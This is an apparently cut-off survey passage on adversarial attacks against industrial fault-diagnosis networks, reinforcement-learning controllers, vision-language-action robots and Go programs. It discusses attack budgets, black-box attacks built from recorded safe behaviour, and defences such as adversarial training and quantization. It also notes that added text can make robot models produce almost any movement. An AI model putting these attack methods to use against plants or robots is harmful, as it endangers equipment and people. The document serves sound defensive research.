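Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. How well it worked in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark depended on the attacks used. Training on one-step attacks with a fixed budget of 0.1 left the TCN's clean accuracy at 0.90 but did not protect it against budgets of 0.05 or 0.2. The network had probably learned to cope with one size of shift while still relying on fragile features. Training on PGD attacks with budgets varying up to 0.3 gave much broader protection but lowered clean accuracy to 0.77.

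Another defence, quantization, rounds each reading to one of a fixed number of levels, so that many small changes disappear. If a sensor's readings span six standard deviations, each of 32 levels is about 0.19 standard deviations wide, and a shift of 0.015 standard deviations moves only about 8% of readings to a different level. With 256 levels, the same shift moves about 64%. Coarse rounding removes more of the attack, but it also removes faint signs of real faults. The TCN's clean accuracy was 0.82 with 32 levels and 0.90 with 256.

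Pozdnyakov and colleagues then combined one-step adversarial training at ε = 0.1 with rounding to 256 levels. For the TCN, the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks was:

| Defence | No attack | Worst attack, ε = 0.06 | Worst attack, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training, varied PGD | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder that rebuilds the readings first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
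| Quantization, 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| One-step training plus 256 levels | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The combination kept nearly all of the clean accuracy, and at ε = 0.30 the TCN still scored at least 0.74 against the five attacks other than PGD. PGD had already reduced the TCN to 0.58 at ε = 0.09, so the paper understates the remaining weakness when it describes it as one against PGD with large budgets. The MLP gained less from the combination, and even the attack from a substitute model reduced it to 0.55 at ε = 0.06.

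Defensive distillation, another of the defences, hid the TCN's weakness from some attacks without removing it. The method trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first, which flattens the gradients that an attacker would use. The protected TCN appeared robust, scoring 0.87 against the one-step attack at ε = 0.30 and 0.81 against PGD. But against an attack built on the substitute model, whose gradients were intact, it scored 0.52 at a budget of only 0.015, compared with 0.62 for the unprotected network.

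All of these figures are upper limits. The team tested every defence against the same six standard attacks, and an attack designed for a particular defence might be more effective.

Better engineering cannot fully prevent the loss of clean accuracy. Suppose a developing fault has shifted every reading by no more than 0.6 standard deviations from normal. An attacker who can change each reading by 0.3 could then produce the same window from either the normal or the faulty state, and no model can classify that window correctly in both cases. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 must therefore miss some faults in their early stages, when a diagnosis is most useful. It must also ignore clues that are reliable but faint. However, the TCN did not necessarily have to lose as much as 13 points.

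Whether the defence is worth the loss in normal accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Without a defence, the TCN scores 0.90 normally and 0.19 under the worst attack at ε = 0.30. With varied PGD training, it scores 0.77 and 0.72. The defence therefore improves average accuracy only if more than about a fifth of all windows are under attack, which few plants expect. But an attacker can choose the moment when a wrong diagnosis does most harm, and average accuracy doesn't reflect this. An operator who worries about one missed fault during a dangerous procedure might accept the extra everyday errors, while one who mainly wants fewer unnecessary inspections probably would not.

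For now, no single defence is the best choice. In the *AADMIP* experiments with C&W attacks, Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that adversarial training worked best near an attack budget of 0.1 and quantization best at almost every other budget.

### Bearings, a single variable and a factory fan

Other studies changed different things, and they differ a good deal in whether anyone could make the same change to a real machine.

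Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, altered bearing vibration recordings from a widely used Case Western Reserve University collection. Six networks had to identify a healthy bearing and nine faults (three damage sizes at each of three locations), and all scored above 99% on clean recordings. With white-box access, the one-step attack caused errors in 66% to 98% of cases, and PGD in 92% to 99.95%.

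Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. PGD succeeded in fewer than a third of cases for five of the networks, but in 96.5% for the sixth, an AlexNet. Unlike the more robust models, the AlexNet did not normalise its data (rescale values to a common average and spread). Adding a normalisation layer made it harder to fool. Chen and Yan also found that disguising one fault as another was easy but making a faulty bearing look healthy seldom worked, which is reassuring because a hidden fault is usually the more dangerous error.

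The paper's own measurements cast doubt on its claim that the changes are imperceptible in the case of PGD. It reports the logarithm of the ratio of the signal's energy to the added noise's energy, which was between 0.61 and 0.88 for PGD. The added noise therefore had between an eighth and a quarter of the signal's energy, compared with only 1% to 3% for the one-step attack.

The attack altered stored data. Each example had 2,048 samples, recorded at 12,000 per second, and the attack changed each sample separately. Someone who controlled the data stream could do that. Producing the same pattern by physically shaking a bearing would be far harder, because the metal and the sensor mounting would distort the vibration, and the paper includes no such test.

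*One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) tests a black-box attack that alters only one process variable. On Tennessee Eastman data, it succeeded almost as often as the most effective gradient-based white-box attack of the time, which alters every variable, and on a set of steel-plate defects it succeeded more often. Adversarial training against the one-variable attack defended the classifiers efficiently and also improved their accuracy, in contrast to the accuracy losses in the later benchmark.

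Small changes adding up cannot explain this result. In the linear detector with 52 sensors, one sensor would have to move by 5.2 standard deviations to have the same effect as all 52 moving by 0.1 each. A one-variable attack needs either a large change or a model that relies heavily on one variable. Altering one instrument's signal is physically possible and easier for an intruder than altering all of them. But a large change to one reading is also the most likely to disagree with the readings around it.

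The only one of these studies to touch a working machine is Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*. At a fibre factory in northern Greece, they tampered with one of ten cooling fans during scheduled eight-hour production stops. The diagnostic models used seven measurements, including vibration, motor current and temperature, to choose between normal operation and three faults. The most accurate of the four networks, a ResNet, responded as follows:

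| Physical change | Most frequent diagnosis | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor moved 5 mm and turned 15° | Normal | 50.4% |
| One motor mounting bolt loosened | Support cracking | 66.9% |
| New bearing fitted to a worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Bearing-cap bolts loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Small magnet attached to the impeller | Impeller unbalancing | 89.3% |

All five changes were physically possible, since the team made them, but some of the diagnoses may not have been wrong. A magnet on an impeller does unbalance it, so a diagnosis of unbalancing is arguably correct. A fan with a crooked sensor is still a normal fan, so the 35.8% of predictions that reported a cracked support are worrying. The worn shaft is the most serious result, because the machine had a real mechanical problem and the model usually classified it as normal.

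The team based its interventions on common faults and maintenance mistakes rather than searching for the change that would mislead the model most. The study is therefore better evidence of how poor workmanship affects the model than of how badly an attacker could mislead it.

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues then kept the ResNet's internal features and trained a new classifier on them, using labelled data from the tampered fan. The best version reached 96.5% accuracy and almost never confused tampering with a real fault. It had learned from examples of the same five changes, on the same motor, in a single training run, so a sixth kind of tampering might still fool it. The paper also misreports the Tennessee Eastman benchmark. The benchmark's tables show that the GRU had the lowest score of any unprotected network, 0.14, and that varied PGD training kept every network above 0.70. The paper instead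 calls the GRU the most robust network and says that adversarial training had little effect against white-box attacks.

### Must altered readings obey the plant's physics?

In the benchmark, attacks could change each of the 1,664 readings independently, but in a real plant, physical laws link them. If more liquid flows into a tank than out of it, the level has to rise. A set of readings that breaks this rule is suspicious even when each reading looks normal by itself. Engineers can therefore object that many of these attacks would be detectable or would represent physically impossible states.

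A small change to the linear detector shows how much such laws might matter. Suppose its 52 sensors form 26 pairs, each measuring the same quantity twice, so that an attacker must move both sensors in a pair together. Their effects cancel if their weights have opposite signs and add if the signs match. With half of the pairs of each kind, the worst-case shift at ε = 0.1 falls by half, from 0.26 to 0.13.

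An attack on a trained network could lose more or less of its effect than this when limited to physically possible readings. The training data all obeyed the plant's physical laws, so training did little to constrain the network's output on readings that break them. The output may change fastest in directions that are physically impossible, and an attacker who had to avoid those directions would lose much of the attack's effect.

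In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if it causes an error and satisfies every stated relation between the inputs. They argue that methods that ignore these relations often produce data that is implausible or easy to detect. But their own method, which builds the relations into the search for an attack, can still mislead classifiers, including ones that look for anomalies in industrial sensor data.

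The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that gradient attacks from image research may stop working on electricity grids when they are constrained to be physically consistent. Attackers also have to balance effectiveness against stealth. The report describes adapted attacks that meet some of these constraints, so the constraints provide only partial protection.

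Some studies check only that each altered value stays within its normal range. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) did this for four learned models that stand in for simulations of heat and flow in nuclear systems. It ran 4,960 attacks, each altering between one and ten inputs, and confirmed that the permitted values lay inside the physical operating limits. This check excludes absurd individual readings but not readings that are impossible together, such as a high inlet flow and a low outlet flow on a tank whose level stays constant.

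The objection is strongest against large changes. Any check on the balance between sensors must tolerate ordinary measurement noise to avoid constant false alarms, and a discrepancy of 0.015 standard deviations might well fall within that tolerance. This comparison is rough because the benchmark's standard deviations come from data that include faults, which makes them larger than in normal operation. A defender could also look for many small discrepancies at once, which add up for the defender much as they do for the attacker. Still, accuracy fell most steeply at budgets below 0.05, where discrepancies are hardest for physical checks to detect. These checks should be much more effective against attacks with a budget of 0.30 and against a large change to a single variable.

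*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews recent attacks that keep their changes physically consistent, and notes that nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law limits an attacker's options. A natural way to measure this would be to repeat the Tennessee Eastman attacks, allowing only changes that satisfy the plant's mass and energy balances.

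### Do newer models do better?

Since 2024, developers have offered general-purpose time-series models, which are trained once on data from many fields and then applied to new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six of them, including Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, on forecasting data from fields such as energy, transport and weather. They ran white-box attacks and attacks that used only a model's inputs and outputs, and limited both the size of each change and the share of time steps an attack could alter. Very small changes could reverse a forecast's trend, make the forecast drift or change its amplitude. Forecasts were most sensitive to changes in the most recent readings.

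Broad training data had therefore not removed the weakness, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on several kinds of task, and designs that use only part of the network at a time, may reduce it. The result applies to fault diagnosis only by analogy, because forecasting a single series involves no laws linking different sensors, and a diagnosis is a choice among classes. There are foundation models for diagnosis, such as *UniFault* (2025) for bearing data. Published attacks on such models are hard to find, so a buyer has no good reason to assume that they are safer than the networks of 2024.

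Newer designs for a single task have also failed. *QSTAformer* (2025) examines a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that judges whether a grid's voltage will remain stable after a disturbance. As the permitted change grew, two gradient attacks made the unprotected model wrong on almost every input. A version of C&W with only partial knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to about 20%. After adversarial training, the model did well on both clean and attacked data. This training may reduce accuracy on clean data less here than in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark because judging stability needs less subtle evidence than telling 28 faults apart.

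Researchers have also attacked models that predict how long a machine will last. *ConfGuard* (2026) cites earlier work in which one fixed pattern of changes to aircraft-engine data misled several models. Some companies now want language-model agents to read such predictions and schedule maintenance. According to *ConfGuard*, no earlier study had traced an attacked prediction through such an agent to the resulting maintenance decision.

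## What happens when the misled model drives a machine?

An operator may have time to question a diagnostic model's wrong answer, but a learned controller's output goes straight to a valve, motor or switch. In a closed loop, feedback then corrects some errors and amplifies others, depending largely on how sharply the controller reacts to its readings.

### How feedback carries an error forward

Let x be the distance of a process from its target, with one measurement a minute. Left alone, this deviation grows by 10% a minute. The controller adds a correction u:

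x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t)

Like the proportional term of a PID controller, u opposes the deviation in proportion to its measured size, with a fixed gain k. The sensor has an error δ of at most 0.1 either way, so u(t) = −k(x(t) + δ(t)), and the deviation follows:

x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)x(t) − kδ(t)

With k = 0.6, half of any deviation remains after each step, and the sensor error adds at most 0.06. If the error always pushes the same way, the deviation goes from 0 to 0.06, 0.09 and 0.105, and settles at 0.06 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.12.

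With k = 1.9, the controller overcorrects. At every step, the deviation changes sign and keeps 80% of its size, and the sensor error adds at most 0.19. An attacker who reverses the sensor error in time with these swings drives the size of the deviation to 0.19, 0.34 and 0.46, and eventually towards 0.19 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.95. The same sensor error now does about eight times as much damage.

Both loops are stable when nobody interferes. A deviation of 1 shrinks below 0.01 within 7 steps with k = 0.6 and within 21 steps with k = 1.9, so an engineer who checked only for stability would pass both. A test with a constant sensor error would make the wrong controller look slightly better, because the lasting deviation is 0.12 with k = 0.6 and about 0.11 with k = 1.9. Errors of ±0.1 in random order reveal a difference, with typical deviations of 0.07 for k = 0.6 and 0.32 for k = 1.9, but 0.32 is only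 a third of the worst case.

Lowering the gain k reduces the worst lasting deviation only until k = 1.1, where the deviation reaches its minimum of 0.11. At k = 0.2, the controller barely restrains the process, and the deviation rises to 0.2.

In a learned controller, the equivalent of k is how much the action changes for a small change in the reading, and it varies with the reading. A network could behave like k = 0.6 over most of its range and like k = 1.9 in a narrow band that ordinary runs seldom enter. The network also reads many sensors, so small errors in each can add up within a single step, before feedback carries them into the next.

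### A process with false readings

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical description of this problem. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the rewards, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ that sets the weight of later rewards.

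The state-adversarial version adds an adversary, ν, and a set B(s) of permitted false readings for each true state s. At every step, the adversary picks ν(s) from B(s) and gives it to the controller instead of s. The controller chooses its action based on ν(s), but the action is applied to the process in state s. If a tank's level is 47% and the controller receives 48%, it sets the valve for 48%, but the level changes from 47%.

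This differs from a change in the process itself, such as a heavier load or more friction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two, because researchers call methods for both problems "robust reinforcement learning". A buyer who hears that a controller is robust should ask which kind of change its developers meant.

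Zhang and colleagues proved that repeated calculation converges on the damage the worst possible adversary can do to a fixed controller. Finding the best controller is harder, and one may not exist. In their three-state example, the controller that is ideal in normal conditions gets no reward once the adversary misreports the states, while one that acts at random still gets some. In some processes, making a controller more robust from one starting state makes it less robust from another, so no controller is best from every starting state.

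They also proved a limit on the damage:

largest loss ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

π(·|s) is the controller's set of action probabilities in state s, ŝ is any permitted false reading of s, and R is the size of the largest reward in one step. D measures how much the false reading changes the action probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). The maximum is over all states and all their permitted false readings, so D plays much the same role as k × δ in the simple loop.

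The limit is weak as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 times R, although no attack could cause a total loss of more than 200 times R. The formula is therefore a useful guarantee only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to training, since it shows that a controller whose actions change little between neighbouring readings cannot lose much.

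### A few time steps can be enough

The first attacks on such controllers were tested in video games. In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied the one-step gradient attack to Atari-playing policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, and small changes to the screen image sharply reduced the scores. The same year, Lin, Hong and colleagues showed in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an attacker who interfered only when the action mattered most did as much damage as one who interfered constantly, with about a quarter as many attacks.

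Zhang and colleagues then attacked simulated walking robots, which are closer to industrial control because their actions are continuous forces. Random noise within the budget left the three robots with 92% to 107% of their normal reward, while the strongest attack of the same size left them with 17% to 23%.

A controller in a plant must stay within safety limits as well as earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning therefore assigns a separate cost to breaking a limit, and trains the controller to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested controllers trained this way on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022).

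An attack meant to change the controller's actions as much as possible lowered the reward but often failed to cause violations. On one driving task, it caused fewer violations than random noise did, probably because the disrupted car never got near the boundary. When Liu and colleagues used the same attack only in states where a violation was already likely, it caused more.

In *The ART of CityLearn*, a thesis on controllers for batteries in buildings, Broda-Milian (2024) found that carefully timed attacks changed the controller's action about as often as randomly timed ones. This doesn't contradict the driving result, because the comparison measures how often actions changed, not how much harm the changes did.

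### Safety can fail while the score stays high

In Liu and colleagues' study, the most effective attack was often one designed to increase the controller's reward. In many tasks, a controller could get more reward by breaking a limit, for instance by driving faster than permitted. Liu and colleagues proved that the ideal controller for such a task reaches the maximum expected cost it is allowed, so it has no margin. False readings that lead it towards more reward therefore also lead it over the limit.

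The results for controllers without any robust training were:

| Simulated task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Violation cost, no attack | Violation cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, straight course | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, straight course | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, straight course | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
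| Four-legged robot, circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

Reward rose in four of the six tasks while safety collapsed, so an operator who watched only output or efficiency would have seen an improvement. In the other two, reward fell sharply, and monitoring performance would have given some warning.

Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on the extra cost from one false reading:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε · (p·C + γC/(1 − γ))

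L is the controller's local steepness, ε the perturbation budget, C the largest cost of a single step, and p the greatest chance that any action taken now leads directly to an unsafe state. Designers can therefore reduce the risk by making the controller less steep, or by lowering p by keeping the process further from its limits.

### An attack built from recordings of safe behaviour

Most of these attacks required the controller's parameters or other networks from its training. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked how much harm an attacker could do without either. Their attacker had 20 recordings of the controller working normally and safely, and a simulator of the same task to practise in, but could not submit trial inputs to the controller and was not told its safety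 limits. During the attack, the attacker could read and alter everything the controller received.

The team tested five simulated tasks, four with cars and drones and one in a driving simulator, each at three budgets. In the car and drone tasks, a run lasts at most 300 steps and the cost is the number of steps that break a limit. At the largest budget in the main results, the average cost rose from almost zero to about 256 on the two straight courses. On the circular courses, it rose from 1.1 to 125 for the car and from 0.2 to 55 for the drone. In the driving simulator, the average cost rose from 0.01 to 12, while the reward barely changed.

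Fan and colleagues' attack did more harm than both kinds of random noise, the only other equal-access methods tested in simulation, in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. Random noise did more harm in the other three, all on straight courses at smaller budgets. More strikingly, the attack beat both methods that used the controller's own reward and cost networks in 7 of the 15 combinations, despite having far less information.

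When the team used recordings of a different controller trained for the same task, the median attack was about as harmful as one based on the targeted controller's own recordings. Keeping one plant's logs secret may therefore give little protection if recordings from a similar plant or the vendor's demonstration are public.

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Their attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with 10 of 25 for two established attacks limited to the same information. The robot never left the track in five runs with random changes of the same size, or in 20 runs without an attack. The team altered the compressed data that the robot's software had extracted from its camera images, so the test represents an intruder who already has access to that software. It doesn't show that someone could do the same by putting an object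 in front of the camera.

The number of violations per run can be a misleading measure of harm. In the circular drone task, larger changes made the drone break its limits more often per step but also ended most runs early, so the total per run fell as the attack became more dangerous.

### Voltage control on a simulated grid

Electricity distributors must keep voltages close to normal, and rooftop solar makes this harder because its output varies. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller on a standard simulated network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. Every hour, the controller set the solar inverters, batteries, voltage regulators and capacitor banks (equipment that helps hold voltage up). A voltage more than 5% above or below normal counted as a violation.

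Over 50 simulated days, the ordinary controller had 650 violations without an attack. A one-step white-box attack on the voltage readings raised this to 3,000, and a repeated gradient attack raised it to 5,437. The one-step attack caused far fewer violations but lowered the reward more, so the reward was again a poor indicator of safety.

The attack could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1. In the units that Chung and Zhang use for voltage elsewhere, that is 10% of the normal value, or twice the deviation that counts as a violation. This is a large change, and the study did not test random errors of the same size. It therefore shows that false readings can make the controller cause violations, but not how much of the damage came from choosing those readings carefully.

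### Robots that follow written instructions

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build these from models that already handle text and images. These models can do a wider range of tasks than the controllers above, but they give an attacker more kinds of input to manipulate.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that place a small coloured patch in the camera's view. The patch reduced success on some simulated tasks to zero, and the team also used it with a physical robot. An attacker using a printed patch doesn't need access to the robot's software during the attack, so this method is more practical than altering sensor data at every step.

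In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction instead. They adapted methods for bypassing language models' safeguards and found that text added once at the start of a task could make commonly used models produce essentially any movement. The effect often lasted for many steps. Conventional controllers don't have this weakness because they don't take instructions in words.

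These models can also fail without an attacker. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that modest changes, such as a different camera position or starting pose, cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. A low success rate under attack may therefore partly reflect the model's difficulty with unfamiliar scenes, so a fair test should include harmless changes for comparison. Fan and colleagues leave vision-language-action models to future work, so it remains open whether recordings of safe behaviour are enough to attack them.

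### Attacks that leave the sensors alone

False readings are only one way to mislead a controller. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy. An attacker who acts through the environment can leave every sensor reading accurate. In such an attack, another participant behaves in a way that the controller handles badly, and may not break any rules.

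The clearest example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using only legal moves.

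The opponent was generally weak at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by letting the program build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same method beat other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself during training. Its opponents were trying to win, but they were versions of KataGo, so they were likely to misjudge the same positions, and none had trained specifically to exploit a fixed copy. Even a huge number of difficult tests can miss a weakness that the tester and the tested model share.

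Attempts at repair have had limited success. KataGo's developers added examples of the losing positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this approach and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on surrounding a ring. Training had taught the program to handle particular examples without removing the underlying mistake.

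Go is in some ways an easy case for a defender, because the rules are fixed, both sides see the whole board and a program can generate unlimited practice games. A road or an electricity market offers none of these advantages. But the attacker in Go gets a turn after every KataGo move, while most plants give outsiders no such regular influence over the process. The risk is greater where several parties' controllers share equipment or a network. Checks for false sensor readings would not detect this kind of attack, because the readings are true.

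### Training a controller to withstand attack

Adversarial training is harder for a controller than for a classifier because a controller's actions determine which situations it encounters next, while a classifier's training examples stay the same however badly it performs. If an attack during training is strong enough to make a robot fall at once, the robot can't learn to walk.

Zhang and colleagues found exactly this problem when they attacked a robot during half of its training steps. They had much better results with a smoothness penalty. During training, this method looks for the permitted false reading that would change the controller's action most, and penalises the size of the change. It works directly on the steepness of the controller. The average rewards were:

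| Simulated robot and condition | Ordinary training | Attacks in half of training steps | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged, no attack | 3,168 | 174 | 3,523 |
| One-legged, strongest attack | 733 | 42 | 1,403 |
| Two-legged, no attack | 4,620 | −11 | 4,912 |
| Two-legged, strongest attack | 914 | −12 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, no attack | 5,271 | 234 | 6,624 |
| Humanoid, strongest attack | 884 | 98 | 6,074 |

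The smoothness penalty improved normal performance on all three robots, most on the humanoid. It protected the humanoid well, but the strongest attack still cut the one-legged robot's reward by 60% and the two-legged robot's by half. For some networks, the same calculations can also prove that an action will not change by more than a given amount, as discussed later.

Later work made adversarial training more workable by introducing attacks gradually. Liu and colleagues increased the attack budget as training went on. Chung and Zhang started attacks at episode 1,000 of 9,000 and used them only half of the time. They tested their voltage controller against a one-step attack and a stronger one. The controller had no violations under either attack when trained on the stronger one, but when trained only on the one-step attack, it still had 257 violations under the stronger one.

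Both robust voltage controllers also did slightly better than the ordinary one when there was no attack. This comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The ordinary controller had 650 violations without an attack, while the robust ones had none even under the attacks they had trained on. This suggests that the ordinary controller had not learned its task very well. Chung and Zhang also tested only the two attacks used in training, and neither aimed directly at causing as many violations as possible.

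In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training brought safety violations close to zero in many cases, but it reduced normal reward by between 10% and 56%, depending on the task and the training attack. For the car on the circular course, training on attacks that maximise reward lowered the violation cost under that attack from 89 to 1.7 and the normal reward from 447 to 275.

The two studies of safe controllers disagree about which defence works best. Liu and colleagues found adversarial training clearly better than smoothness penalties. Fan and colleagues tested controllers that Liu's team had released and found nearly the reverse. Their figures for violation cost under the recording-based attack, at a budget of 0.10, include:

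| Training of the controller | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, straight course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| Adversarial, on reward-maximising attacks | 67 | 29 | 210 |
| Adversarial, on cost-maximising attacks | 65 | 43 | 108 |
| Random noise | 72 | 47 | 259 |
| Smoothness penalty, using cost-maximising attacks | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0 |

The budgets may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained and tested with budgets of 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones, so a budget of 0.10 is two to four times the training budget. Adversarial training may protect controllers well up to that budget and fail quickly beyond it. Fan and colleagues also tested only one controller for each combination of task and defence, and reinforcement learning results vary considerably between training runs.

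The smoothness penalty also cut the drone's normal reward on the straight course from 1,137 to 553. Another version left the drone with almost no reward, so Fan and colleagues excluded it from the comparison. A controller that gives the same output for every input is perfectly smooth, and a drone that hardly moves stays within the speed limit, but neither does useful work. Lowering the gain too far in the simple loop causes the same problem.

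Broda-Milian used alternating training on a controller for building batteries. In this method, a second network learns to mislead the controller, the controller adapts, and the cycle repeats. When the second network could make large changes, the controller learned never to charge or discharge the battery. No attack could make that policy worse, but it made the battery useless. When the second network could make only smaller changes, the controller learned to use the battery, and attacks changed its behaviour much less than before. But its performance without attacks had fallen so far that, under some attacks, it still used more energy than an ordinary controller under the same attack.

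Restricting the controller to a short list of charging levels, instead of letting it choose any value, was simpler and helped more. It reduced the effect of attacks by about three-quarters. With only a few levels, small changes to the output often lead to the same final action. The restriction may not suit a process that needs fine adjustment.

Operators can also clean the controller's inputs instead of changing the controller. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, passed a simulated car's readings through three filters and averaged the results. One filter added a little random noise, and the other two rebuilt the readings from a simplified description of normal data. On a simulated motorway, a one-step attack raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each filter alone reduced it to about 0.25, and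 the three together reduced it to 0.09. However, as in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the attack was not adapted to the defence.

A wider safety margin is less elegant but easier to understand. Fan and colleagues tested cars that were trained by a different method and had learned to drive more slowly than necessary. These cars earned 7% to 15% less reward but never broke a limit at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had the cars' parameters. At a budget of 0.20, Fan and colleagues' attack caused 29 to 68 violations per run, compared with 257 for the faster car. With a wider margin, a wrong action is less likely to break a limit, and a fallback controller has more time to take over.

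## What would an attacker need, and has it happened?

Most of the experiments so far assumed the attacker could already change the model's inputs. An attacker targeting a working plant would first have to gain that ability. They would also need to know enough to choose a damaging change and have a chance to make it at a useful moment. Even then, the attack would succeed only if no other safeguard prevented the outcome.

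### Influence over the readings or the scene

In a typical plant, a sensor sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls one part of the process. The PLCs report to a supervisory system, which shows operators the state of the plant and can pass the data to a diagnostic model. An intruder could alter a reading anywhere along this path. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) assumes an insider who can change data on its way to the PLCs, and calls this a standard assumption.

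The assumption is often reasonable for an attacker who is already inside the network. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) points out that many plants still use decades-old devices that cannot authenticate or encrypt their messages. Experiments tend to skip the question of how the attacker gets in. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, identifies a remote-access gateway as the way into one test network but leaves the break-in out of scope.

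An attacker is much less likely to control every reading. Different PLCs, often of different makes, usually run different stages of a plant, so an intruder who takes over one PLC can alter only the readings that pass through it. The attacks on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, however, could alter the readings from all 52 sensors.

Connecting an AI system can give attackers new ways in. CISA advises plants to push data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the OT network. This helps protect the equipment, but not the data after it leaves that network. Erba and colleagues note that an attacker could also tamper with readings on the server that stores them or on the computer that runs the detector.

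Some attacks need no network access. The coloured patches misled robots through the camera, and the team at the Greek fibre factory changed the fan itself.

### Knowledge of the model and the process

*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows the detector's parameters and how the physical process behaves. A model of the process lets the attacker predict the next hour and plan a sequence of false readings, instead of only adjusting each reading as it arrives. For power grids, *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) considers limited knowledge more realistic, because grids are dispersed and complex, access to their control functions is restricted, and the collected data contain errors.

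An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can use a substitute model instead. Researchers often build one by submitting trial inputs to the target and observing its outputs, but in a plant each trial could raise an alarm, so Erba and colleagues ruled this out. Their black-box attacker knew only that the detector used deep learning, and trained a model on readings intercepted from the plant. The attack still worked against three different neural network designs. Fan and colleagues' attack on safe controllers also worked without trial inputs.

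An intruder might also steal the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an exercise in which Microsoft's security testers entered the company's network with a valid account and copied a model and its training data. They then prepared adversarial inputs offline that worked on the live service. Keeping parameters secret is therefore a defence only while the computers that store them are secure. CISA also warns that pooling a plant's operating data for an AI project could help an attacker plan more targeted physical damage.

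### Timing

Attacks on stored data have no deadline. In a running plant, the attacker has to compute each change before the next reading arrives, sometimes within 10 milliseconds. Erba and colleagues met this deadline on a real industrial testbed. Slower processes give the attacker more time. For example, the cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built received new readings only every five minutes.

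Waiting for the right moment may be harder than computing quickly, because the intruder has to stay undetected until, for example, the process is close to a limit.

### An outcome that other safeguards do not stop

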